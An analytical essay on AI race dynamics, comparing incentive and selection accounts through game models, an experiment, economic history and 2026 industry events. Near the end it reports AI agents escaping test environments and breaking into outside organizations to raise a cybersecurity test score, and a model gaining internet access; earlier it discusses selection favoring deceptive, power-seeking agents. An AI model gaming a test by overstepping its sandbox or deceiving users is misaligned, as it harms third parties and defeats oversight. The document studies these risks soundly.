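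A developer that calculates would see that becoming unsafe cut its own payoff from 4.5 to 4.05, and would go back to being safe. An imitator would instead compare the unsafe developer's 4.05 with the safe developers' 4.0 and be slightly more likely to copy the unsafe one. Once a second developer becomes unsafe, the two unsafe developers get about 3.83 each and the safe ones 3.5, so the incentive to imitate grows as more developers switch. In a population of twelve, it takes two unsafe developers to start this process.

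The 82 percent threshold also applies to developers who calculate their payoffs, but for them it is a level of confidence that the rival is safe. If a developer thinks its rival is safe with probability q, its expected payoff is q/2 from being safe and k(1 + q)/2 from being unsafe. These are the same expressions as before with q in place of x, so at p = 0.7 being safe is the better choice if q is above 82 percent.

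Changing a degree of confidence is very different from changing a share of the population. Two developers could raise q from 50 percent to 95 percent in a month by letting inspectors into each other's offices, even if everyone else in the industry was unsafe. An imitator wouldn't use the inspectors' reports, because it doesn't try to predict what others will do.

A calculating developer that knew nothing about its rival and gave each possibility even odds would be safe only above p = 0.78, just like the imitators. So strategic reasoning and imitation lead to different results in this band only if the developers know something about each other.

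### Selection without deaths

The "selection" in this model consists entirely of copying. The same 100 developers remain throughout, and even a disaster only takes away what a developer has earned. In the brief on evolutionary game theory, Han describes the winning behavior as "selected by natural selection", but the behavior spreads because people decide to adopt it. The same equation would describe an industry in which unsafe companies grew and safe ones shrank, but Han and colleagues did not base their argument on that.

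Because the model relies on copying, its results depend on what people can see of their rivals' earnings. Imitators in the model compare average payoffs, which count disasters at their true frequency, but real executives see only a handful of outcomes. At p = 0.7, three in ten unsafe developers avoid disaster, and one that avoids it against a safe rival earns 1.5, three times as much as a developer in a safe race. Executives who copied the most successful company would usually be copying an unsafe one that had been lucky. Imitation would make them careful only if the risk were well above 0.78.

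In other respects, the model favors imitation more than an actual industry would. Companies imitate one another slowly, and they know things about particular rivals that the model's 100 anonymous developers do not. If random switches are rare and the population starts out almost entirely safe, it can also take a very long time to tip away from safety. An AI race might be over before the population reaches the long-run result.

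### More teams and longer races

The thresholds rise when more than two teams compete in the same race. If N teams are all safe, each gets 1/N instead of 1/2, while a single unsafe team still wins the whole prize. All-safe is then an equilibrium only if k is at most 1/N, and so only if p is at least 1 − 1/(Ns). Han and colleagues derive the corresponding threshold for imitation, which is 0.94 for five teams. Applying both formulas with s = 1.5 gives:

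| Teams in the race | Safety is better for the group above | All-safe is an equilibrium above | Imitation favors safety above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

With ten teams, at any risk from 0.33 to 0.93, all would gain from a safe race but none would keep to it. Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams usually make a race more dangerous. Because the danger here grows with the number of teams under either calculation, finding that crowded fields of AI are less careful would not help decide between the two accounts.

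The thresholds for a short race stay the same even if an unsafe developer's disaster also takes away some or all of its safe rival's payoff, because the safe rival had lost the prize anyway and had almost nothing left to lose. This result assumes that losing the race means losing only the prize, so it does not apply to a disaster that could also ruin the loser, its other products or its staff.

Copycats don't change the thresholds of a short race either. A copycat responds to an unsafe rival from the second round, but by then it is behind and never catches up.

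In a very long race, the prize matters little compared with the income from each round. With b = 4, c = 1 and no chance of being caught, two safe developers get 1 each per round and two unsafe ones get 2(1 − p) each, so safety is better for the group only when p is above 0.5. But copycats beat unsafe developers once p exceeds 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, imitation makes developers more careful than is best for the group, and Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking in that range.

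That recommendation depends on how the payoff matrix treats copycats. A copycat that meets an unsafe rival is unsafe from the second round on, but its payoff leaves out the risk of disaster. If it bore the same risk as its rival, copycats would spread only when that risk is above 0.5, and there would be no range in which developers are too careful. The short-race thresholds do not depend on this, because a copycat that loses the prize has almost nothing to lose in a disaster.

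Han and colleagues say they used a model because they could not easily get data on the AI race. They have since extended it, for instance to cover penalties and voluntary pledges. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) summarizes these extensions. Han has now helped test a version of the model on people.

### The race played for money

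Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up participants recruited online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 people. The race went as follows:

1. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half.
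2. Each round also paid a small amount. Two safe players got 1 unit each and two unsafe players got 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.
3. After the fifth round, and after each later one, the race ended with a probability of 20 percent, so it lasted nine rounds on average.
4. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. Players who were level split the prize.
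5. A player who won or tied then faced a possible setback that wiped out all of that player's earnings from the race. The risk was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. The loser faced no such risk.

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, and each pair played at only one of these levels. If players had to be safe or unsafe throughout, their expected payoffs in units would be:

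| Maximum risk | Both safe | Leading | Both unsafe | Trailing | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | deadlock, narrowly |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | stag hunt |

In this simplified version, Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that all-safe becomes an equilibrium once the maximum risk reaches about 52 percent. By the test for risk dominance, imitation favors safety once the maximum risk reaches about 66 percent. The treatment with a 60 percent risk therefore falls in the range where players who trust each other could stay safe but imitators would not.

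Real players can react during the race. A player who plays Unsafe once and then Safe finishes half a step ahead of someone who always plays Safe and wins almost without risk, so always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore add two copycat strategies, which repeat the rival's last move. One starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe.

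With these four strategies, the equilibria at 10 and 60 percent are unsafe from the first round. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is the copycat that starts with Safe. Against an unsafe rival, it falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there. It loses the prize but keeps about 17 units of round payments without facing the setback. Racing level with the rival would bring an expected 7 units.

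Strict strategic calculation and strong imitation therefore make similar forecasts for the full game. Both predict a great deal of unsafe play at 60 percent and hardly any at 90 percent. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, give the figures for the imitation model when payoffs matter a lot:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices predicted under strong imitation | Unsafe choices by participants |
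|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 56% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56% |

Participants did not behave like this. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the hypothesis that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They found no difference. They had also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would influence how often they chose Unsafe. The results did not support this either, and the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction, with people who chose riskier gambles playing Safe a little more often.

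The 10 percent treatment was added after the first participants' choices had departed from the original model. People chose Unsafe more often in it, and the difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages. The evidence is weak, however, because 69 percent of the participants in this treatment were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment, and the difference in Unsafe choices is no longer significant in a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk and treats the two players in a pair as connected.

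### The rival's last move and the fear of falling behind

After both planned hypotheses were rejected, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns in the individual rounds. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high in a regression that also included the player's own last move and position in the race. Pham and colleagues reanalyzed the data with a different statistical method and also found that the rival's last move best predicted people's choices. But in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, the effect of the rival's move fell just short of significance (p = 0.057).

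The evidence on falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe. This effect is barely significant when the analysis includes each player's first-round choice (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate has the opposite sign, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe. In a simpler regression with a single effect for all situations, being ahead is also associated with slightly more unsafe play. Fear of falling behind may have driven some players in some positions, but these data don't establish that it did so in general.

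All these patterns are correlations. A player's choice depends on the whole history of the race, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution against treating the link between one move and the next as causal. An experiment in which a computer played the rival and chose its moves at random would show whether the link is causal.

If the response to the rival is real, both accounts can explain it. A strategic player might take the rival's unsafe move as a sign of more to come and speed up to avoid losing the prize. An imitator might copy a choice that had visibly earned more. In this game an unsafe move always earns more in that round than a safe one would, so a player who copied the rival and a player who copied success would do the same thing. A variant in which Unsafe sometimes earned less in the same round could distinguish the two, because only the player who copied success would then stop copying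 the rival's unsafe moves.

### How strong was selection?

Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted their imitation model to the results. In their standard case, β is 2, so a player who is compared with a rival earning 3 units more is almost certain to copy that rival. The best fit has a β of 0.01 and more frequent random switching. With that β, even a lead of 50 units, half the prize, raises the chance of copying only from 50 percent to 62 percent.

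Such a fit does little to support the selection account. If payoffs did not matter, the four strategies would be equally common in the long run. Each has a counterpart with Safe and Unsafe swapped, so half of all choices would be unsafe. Participants chose Unsafe between 56 and 64 percent of the time, so a model with almost no selection was bound to come close. The model correctly predicts more unsafe play at the lowest risk, but any account in which people care somewhat about losing their money would predict the same.

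The experiment also did not contain the process that the model describes. Each person played a single race against one rival and never learned how other pairs had fared, so nobody could copy the most successful players. Unsuccessful players did not drop out either. The value of β measures how well a history of copying, which the participants did not have, would reproduce the averages. To test imitation, researchers would need people to play many races against changing rivals while seeing what everyone else had earned. The most informative risk level would be one at which trusting players could stay safe but imitators would not.

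The experiment was a fairer test of the incentive account, and its results counted against the strict form of that account. Researchers had set the payoffs in advance, in money, so nobody could choose them afterwards to suit the result. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent cut the expected earnings of two unsafe players from 27 units to 7, but people chose Unsafe as often as before. Participants may have enjoyed winning for its own sake, or they may not have worked out the odds. The first explanation adds a payoff that nobody had measured, and the second drops the assumption that players can see which actions lead to which outcomes.

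A looser form of the incentive account fits the results better. The participants seem to have paid attention to their rivals, and they adjusted within minutes, before any process of growth or failure could have acted. But they did not respond to the size of a risk that would take effect only at the end. If developers behave similarly, news about a competitor's release schedule would change their conduct more than a new estimate of the probability of disaster.

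It is uncertain how similar developers are to the participants, who played for a few pounds in a task that lasted about 20 minutes and risked only their own winnings. A company has lawyers, a board and months to think, so it may calculate better than an online participant. It also has investors who watch its rivals, which could make it respond to those rivals even more strongly than the participants did.

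Payoffs alone do little to determine how players behave. Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race with the same payments and three levels of risk. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 percent, compared with 56 percent for people. Each model's behavior also varied less than people's did. The differences between models may partly reflect poor arithmetic. In a separate check, a small Qwen model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time.

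## Whether the selection account says anything more

In the imitation model of Han and colleagues, selection consists entirely of developers deciding to copy one another, and people have reasons for what they decide. A skeptic may therefore suspect that the selection account is the incentive account in biological language. This restatement argument goes as follows:

1. In an AI race, selection works through the choices of people who adopt, fund or copy.
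2. Incentives explain those choices.
3. The predictions of the selection account follow from those incentives.
4. So the selection account adds words to the incentive account, but no predictions.

Some writing about selection makes it sound like a restatement of the coordination account. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, introduces evolution into its discussion of automation with the words "We can re-frame this as a general trend resulting from evolutionary dynamics". If the selection account were only a re-framing, it would predict nothing that the coordination account doesn't.

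### The premises

Suppose developer C tests its models for three months, loses money, and closes when it can no longer pay for its data centers. Nobody decided that C should close, but it closed because customers chose faster rivals and investors refused to put in more money, and all of them had reasons. Nearly everything that happens to developers today results from choices like these, so selection seems to work through people's choices. AI systems that controlled their own copying, which worry Hendrycks as well as Boudry and Friederich, would be an exception.

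It is less clear that incentives explain the choices. An executive at developer D may adopt three-week tests because the leading company uses them, without asking whether they help. A supporter of the restatement argument can answer that copying is sensible for someone who can't work out what is best. It takes little effort, and a manager who fails in the usual way gets less blame than one who fails with an original idea. That explains why the executive copies somebody, but not why the tests last three weeks rather than twelve, which depends on which company happened to be doing well. The supporter could count every habit and mistake as a response to some incentive, but then the premise would be true of any choice, and the incentive account would be even harder to test.

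The claim that the predictions follow from the incentives is the weakest of the three, because it doesn't specify whose incentives. The head of A may have good reasons to test for three months. An investor may want to back whichever company grew most last year, and have no opinion about testing. Together, their choices may shorten the industry's average test, but predicting that requires knowing not only their motives but also how long each developer tests, how fast each one grows, and who enters or leaves the industry. A game theorist can include all this in a larger model, with investors, customers and future founders as extra players. That model may well give the right answer, but it will do so by tracking which developers grow and which disappear, as the selection account does.

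### Alchian and Penrose

Economists had a similar dispute about ordinary companies. In the 1940s, Richard Lester argued that managers do not think in terms of the cost calculations in economics textbooks, and Fritz Machlup argued that they do. Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought both positions were beside the point. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), he pointed out that managers cannot follow the instruction "maximize your profits" when the future is uncertain, because every choice has a range of possible results. But firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they lose money, whatever their managers intended. A surviving firm need not be good at what it does, only better than its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf".

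Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has gas stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be traveling, even though the travelers don't know. If the gas stations were moved to another road, the pattern of traffic would change even though no traveler had changed course.

Another of his examples is closer to an AI race. Wages rise, and every manager says that they do not adjust their workforce in response. Firms that already used less labor for the same amount of machinery now have lower costs than the others, so they are more likely to survive, and the average firm then uses less labor. Alchian concluded that asking managers about their reasoning could not show whether the economists' predictions were right.

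Suppose, similarly, that investors come to prefer AI developers that release models often. None of twelve developers shortens its tests, but those with long tests shrink and those with short tests grow. The average test, weighted by developer size, still gets shorter. The incentive account, applied to these twelve developers, predicts that the average will fall only if some of them shorten their tests. Researchers could check which account is right by measuring how much of the change came from developers changing their tests and how much from changes in developers' sizes.

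Alchian also warned against treating survival as proof of foresight. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. An AI developer may likewise have outlasted its rivals because of luck rather than its testing schedule, but others may copy the schedule anyway.

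Edith Penrose, another economist, criticized the biological side of this reasoning in a 1952 article, "Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm". She argued that an analogy can explain something only if the two processes have enough in common, and that firms differ from organisms because the people in them have motives. A theory that ignores how people strive for profit omits a main cause of what firms do.

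Penrose also disliked the politics of the analogy. In a passage quoted in Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, she objected that it surrounds the growth of firms with "an aura of 'naturalness' and even inevitability" and draws attention away from human decisions, ethics and public policy. In a footnote, she quotes the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, who described the growth of a large business as survival of the fittest and compared it to sacrificing the early buds on a rose bush to produce one splendid flower. Her warning also applies to the claim that careless AI developers are bound to win.

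*Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing* (Garcia Gojon 2023) discusses another of Penrose's objections, that if economists can know which firms will survive, firms can know it too and profit from the knowledge. Alchian's article contains a partial answer. An economist can say which kinds of firm would do well if wages rose and which if they fell, without predicting what wages will do. Similarly, someone studying AI could say that slow-testing developers will lose ground if customers can't tell tested models from untested ones, even if no developer knows whether customers can. The answer is only partial because developers can read such studies and change course.

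Alchian replied to Penrose in 1953 that his theory "stands independently of the biological analogy". He explained that readers of an earlier draft had urged him to add the biology to make the basic idea easier to understand. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, suspects that this reply may have been an easy way out. But he also finds that Alchian's argument was mainly statistical and grew out of his training in statistics and his work on military planning at the RAND Corporation.

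If Alchian was right, the restatement argument is half right. Someone could remove every biological word from his article and the prediction about wages would remain, but that prediction comes from working out which firms survive, a step that the incentive account of the managers lacks. The reply is less successful against Penrose's complaint about motives. Alchian did not deny that managers plan ahead, and in the introduction to Alchian's *Choice and Cost under Uncertainty* (2006), the editor Daniel Benjamin writes that Alchian's unit of analysis was always the individual. But a theory of which practices survive explains little about why anyone tried them. In 1955 Penrose proposed a theory in which the growth of firms depends on the search for profits. Much later, she became friendlier to evolutionary economics and said that she no longer took human deliberation for granted.

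Many economists have used Alchian's argument in a way that helps the skeptic. If competition leaves only firms that do what a perfect calculator would have done, economists can treat firms as if they calculated, and the selection account predicts nothing new. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, defend a version of this view, in which markets "adopt" the firms that fit them best. Alchian was more cautious, noting that survivors can come only from "the various actions actually tried". Suppose AI developers test their models for 4 to 12 weeks, but a 2-week test would be the most profitable. Developers that calculated correctly would all move to 2 weeks, while selection alone would bring them to 4 weeks and leave them there until somebody tried a shorter test.

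### Two passages without the evolution

If the restatement argument is right, it should be possible to rewrite what people say about selection in AI as plain claims about incentives, without losing anything. Hendrycks expects companies and states to "adopt the most effective possible AI agents in order to beat their rivals". In terms of incentives, the passage might read:

Every company and government expects to gain on its rivals by using the most effective AI agent it can get, and to fall behind if its rivals use a better one. Each therefore chooses the most effective agent, even if it would prefer one with stricter rules.

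This loses nothing, because "in order to beat their rivals" already states a motive. But Hendrycks goes on to predict, in the same sentence, that these agents will tend to be deceptive, seek power and have weak moral constraints. An incentive theorist could say that companies judge agents by their results and can't always see how the agents got them, so companies sometimes choose agents that cheat. That describes a single round of choices, but Hendrycks has in mind many rounds, with later agents modeled on the successful ones.

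Suppose that 10 percent of sales agents mislead customers. These agents sell more, so developers make three copies of each misleading agent for every two copies of an honest one. After one round, about 14 percent of agents are misleading, and after ten rounds more than 85 percent are, although no buyer asked for a misleading agent. The rewritten passage leaves out this accumulation. An incentive theorist can put it back by repeating the buyers' choice ten times and tracking the shares, but that is calculating selection. The calculation also assumes that misleading agents keep selling more, which would stop being true if customers learned to recognize them.

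The other passage comes from a paper about a slower danger. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over their economies, governments and cultures without any AI system seizing power. These institutions have served people fairly well, they say, partly because they needed people's work and participation. As machines become better at this work, decision-makers face pressure to use fewer humans, and "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." As a claim about incentives, this might read:

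> People who run companies, governments and cultural institutions expect to lose customers, money or their jobs if they keep humans in roles that machines fill better, so most of them will stop resisting the switch to machines.

The rewriting loses the original sentence's main point, which is about people who do not give in. Suppose one of ten equally large accounting firms keeps its human staff because its owner believes in doing so and can accept lower profits. The other nine switch to AI and grow by 10 percent a year, while the owner's firm shrinks by 10 percent a year. On the incentive account, the owner values loyalty above profit and has no reason to change. The owner never changes, but after ten years the firm's market share has fallen from 10 percent to about 1.5 percent.

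A supporter of the restatement argument could instead appeal to the clients' incentives, since clients prefer cheaper accountants and will leave a firm that keeps its staff. This version preserves nearly all of the selection account, but it is about clients rather than owners. Persuading owners to value human staff would help if the owners' incentives explained the change, but if the clients' incentives explain it, persuasion would only determine which owners lose their clients.

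The original sentence is also too confident. Kulveit and colleagues are more careful later in the paper, where they write that companies with strict human oversight would "likely" be at a significant disadvantage, "potentially" to the point of becoming uncompetitive. Both versions assume that technical progress will continue without interruption, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes in scenarios of this kind. If machines stopped improving, the pressure to replace people would level off under either account.

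Other parts of the paper fit the coordination account much better than the selection account. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to invest less in human skills as soon as they foresee that AI will take over the work. A student may decide not to train as a translator before any translator has lost a job. Only an incentive can explain this, because selection can't respond to something that hasn't happened yet.

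The history of "Sydney" is the opposite case. Sydney was a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became part of the training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that even models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, fall into similar behavior after a few lines of prompting. The users wanted to amuse or warn people, and the journalists wanted a story. These incentives explain each post and article, but nobody was trying to pass the personality on to other companies' models. Developers now usually modify their products to suppress it.

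### Four thought experiments

The two accounts should differ most clearly in extreme cases. For example, every AI developer might be run by people who do not care about winning, and who accept the customers and investment that come to them but never chase either. On the incentive account, none of them would have a reason to cut testing, so tests would stay as long as they are. On the selection account, existing differences in habit would be enough to shorten the average test. In the earlier example of ten developers, those that tested for 4 weeks grew by 50 percent a year and those that tested for 12 weeks grew by 20 percent. If these rates continued for five years and no developer changed its tests, the average test, weighted by developer size, would shrink from 8 weeks to about 6.

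A supporter of the restatement argument can fairly point to the incentives of customers and investors, who still care about speed in this case. If they were indifferent too, the fast testers would not grow any faster and the effect would disappear. But anyone who looked only at the developers, as people do in most discussions of the race, would miss the effect.

Suppose there are only two developers and neither can fail, perhaps because they are government projects in rival countries with fixed, guaranteed budgets. If their payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, the incentive account predicts that both will rush, perhaps within weeks. The selection account barely applies, because neither developer can grow, shrink, close or be replaced. Each could still copy the other if the other was doing better, and then the accounts could disagree in the range of risk where developers that trust each other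 stay safe but imitators do not. Without copying, selection could operate only inside the projects, for instance if each director gave more staff to the teams that finished first.

In the third case, all current developers agree to test for three months and inspectors confirm that they do, but anyone may start a new company. Suppose each developer prefers mutual restraint to leading, as in a stag hunt. If these developers are the only players, game theory predicts that the agreement can last. The selection account draws attention to newcomers, who have not signed the agreement and may differ from the developers who have. A game theorist can answer that a founder who sees a gap in the market is also following an incentive, and economists routinely include such entry in their models.

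Selection still adds something here, because the founders who enter are not typical of those who could. Suppose each potential founder has a 0.5 percent chance, independently of the others, of being optimistic or careless enough to start a company that rushes. With a thousand potential founders, the chance that at least one starts such a company is over 99 percent, even though the typical founder would stay out. If only five people or organizations in the world can raise the money, the chance is about 2.5 percent. So whether such an agreement can last depends heavily on the cost of building a frontier model. A newcomer would also have to attract customers before it put much pressure on the others.

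The existing developers might be able to keep newcomers out. Hendrycks tells a deliberately optimistic story in which a careful company called OpenMind discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that others have little incentive to develop their own, which prevents selection from starting. Hendrycks considers this story highly improbable, and thinks that stopping natural selection among AI systems would take "unprecedented global and economic coordination".

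In the last case, developers copy winners without understanding why they won. Suppose developer E has far more computer chips than its rivals, which earns it an extra $10 billion a year. It also tests its models for only three weeks, and the resulting faults cost it $1 billion a year. The rivals see that E tests briefly and makes $9 billion a year more than they do. They can't get the chips, so they copy the short tests, and each loses $1 billion a year. A rival that understood its own interests would have kept its long tests.

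The rivals may not notice their mistake. Alchian observed that in a changing environment nobody can compare the result of one action with what another would have produced. If fast-growing demand for AI doubles a developer's revenue in the year it shortens its tests, the short tests will look like a success. The mistake can last until some developer combines plenty of chips with long tests, earns $1 billion more than E and becomes the one others copy. Alchian thought people who copied others imperfectly could discover improvements this way by accident.

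Of the four cases, this one is the strongest evidence against the restatement argument, because the practice spreads even though it doesn't benefit the developers who adopt it, their customers or their investors. A supporter of the argument can describe the rivals as pursuing profit with a false belief about testing, but can't predict which false belief they will hold without knowing who won last year and what else the winner was doing.

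### When selection adds a prediction

The skeptic is right that selection among developers rarely involves anything except people making choices. But those choices can have results that do not follow from the developers' own incentives. Provided that developers' habits last and affect how they fare, the selection account adds a prediction when:

- new developers can enter without joining an existing agreement, and there are enough potential founders that a few will be unusually careless or optimistic;
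- developers that refuse to change can shrink or close, so that the industry changes although none of its members does;
- the people in charge are indifferent to winning, or wrong about what helps them win, while customers and investors still reward speed;
- developers copy successful rivals without knowing which of their practices caused the success.

It adds no prediction when:

- the same few developers or governments stay in the race whatever they do, and do not copy one another;
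- every developer already works in the same way and no newcomer does anything different;
- developers know which practice serves them best and can switch to it at once, in which case both accounts name the same practice and the incentive account has it arriving sooner;
- developers are reacting to something that has not happened yet, such as a law that takes effect next year;
- the most profitable practice is one that nobody has tried.

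## What developers did when they agreed that AI was moving too fast

In the second half of 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies said publicly that AI was advancing too fast, and two of those companies slowed some of their work. Their conduct offers a rough test of the two accounts. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, the incentive account predicts three things:

- Leaders favor a slowdown that binds everyone.
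- No developer slows down much on its own.
- Developers change course soon after they see more danger, or once they can check what their rivals are doing.

The selection account predicts two others:

- A developer that slows down loses ground to rivals or newcomers, whatever its leaders want.
- New practices spread from developers that are visibly doing well to the rest.

Anyone who draws up such a list of predictions in December 2026 already knows what happened, which makes it easier to pick ones that fit. Developers' stated support for a joint slowdown is also weak evidence, because developers in a deadlock have good reasons to claim they want to slow down.

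### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some of the best evidence about incentives predates these events. Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they promise. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the rival's release and judge that the change would not add meaningfully to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

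Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 says more generally that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them, and that Google's own adoption may depend on what others do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 similarly said in a footnote that Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. The February 2026 version went further by separating the measures Anthropic planned to take whatever its rivals did from a stricter set it recommended for the whole industry.

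Suppose developers A and B both have OpenAI's clause. A tests its models for 12 weeks, and B releases a dangerous model after 4. A may now cut its tests to 5 weeks, but B can't use the clause to cut its own, because A is still more careful. The clause therefore prevents two developers that both have it from repeatedly undercutting each other in a race to the bottom. It gives less protection if a third developer does not test at all, because A and B could then both cut their tests to a week, unless they judged that this would add to the overall risk.

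In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a developer would lower its safeguards without waiting for a rival to go first. Restraint that depends on what rivals do makes more sense in a stag hunt or a repeated game, and it resembles the copycat strategy in the model by Han and colleagues. The clauses also allow selection by copying, since a careless practice could spread to careful developers before any of them had lost customers. But a clause that permits a company to lower its safeguards is evidence only of what the company expected, and doesn't establish that it lowered them.

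### The calls for a slowdown

The public calls followed a series of alarming disclosures. 凤凰网's *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* (2026), a Chinese summary of Axios reporting, lists them by date. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during similar tests.

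The employees' statement appeared between those two disclosures. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asks only for US government support in developing the tools for a joint slowdown, not for any company to defy competitive pressure and slow down alone. The published list has 1,171 names, slightly fewer than first reported, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that his company had helped word the text.

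John Schulman, the chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Such knowledge would help a great deal in a stag hunt but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Leo Gao of OpenAI was more pessimistic, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

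Amodei published the first of two essays on pacing on September 12 and gave two reasons for a change of mind. Since about the summer, AI had greatly accelerated its own development, and the Hugging Face incident had shown that a large group of agents could attack targets that nobody had told them to attack. More capable agents that behaved as badly might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. An extra year or two had since become much more valuable, which raised the payoff from mutual restraint.

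The essay proposed that each developer give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. We would expect this from the incentive account, since evaluators do little to slow a developer down, while the steps that would slow it down depended on others.

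*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records that three rivals responded within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier appeals, wrote after an hour that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that developers needed to pace frontier development. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of the three specified how much development should slow.

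Selection, which works through growth and failure, could not have produced that much agreement in a day. But the developers agreed only in words, which is easy to do. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. If assurance would be enough to make both slow down, the game is closer to a stag hunt. Martin also points to pressure from investors not to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after the essay.

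### A lawsuit and a one-page accord

Antitrust law gave the companies another reason to hesitate. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had already asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

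Antitrust law exists because agreements between companies to compete less usually hurt their customers. To a customer, an agreement to release better models later can look much like an agreement to raise prices. The suit therefore makes mutual restraint riskier than it appears in a payoff table, at least if the companies arrange it among themselves. A company that slows down alone runs less legal risk, which may be one reason companies later slowed down separately.

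On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it is voluntary. The accord concerns supervision within each company. A company could comply with all four layers without slowing down, so the accord did not solve the problem that the employees had described.

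### What OpenAI and Anthropic slowed

OpenAI paused some of its work twice. On August 18 it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes this second pause and the changes that followed, including training frontier models without live internet access and adding a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds.

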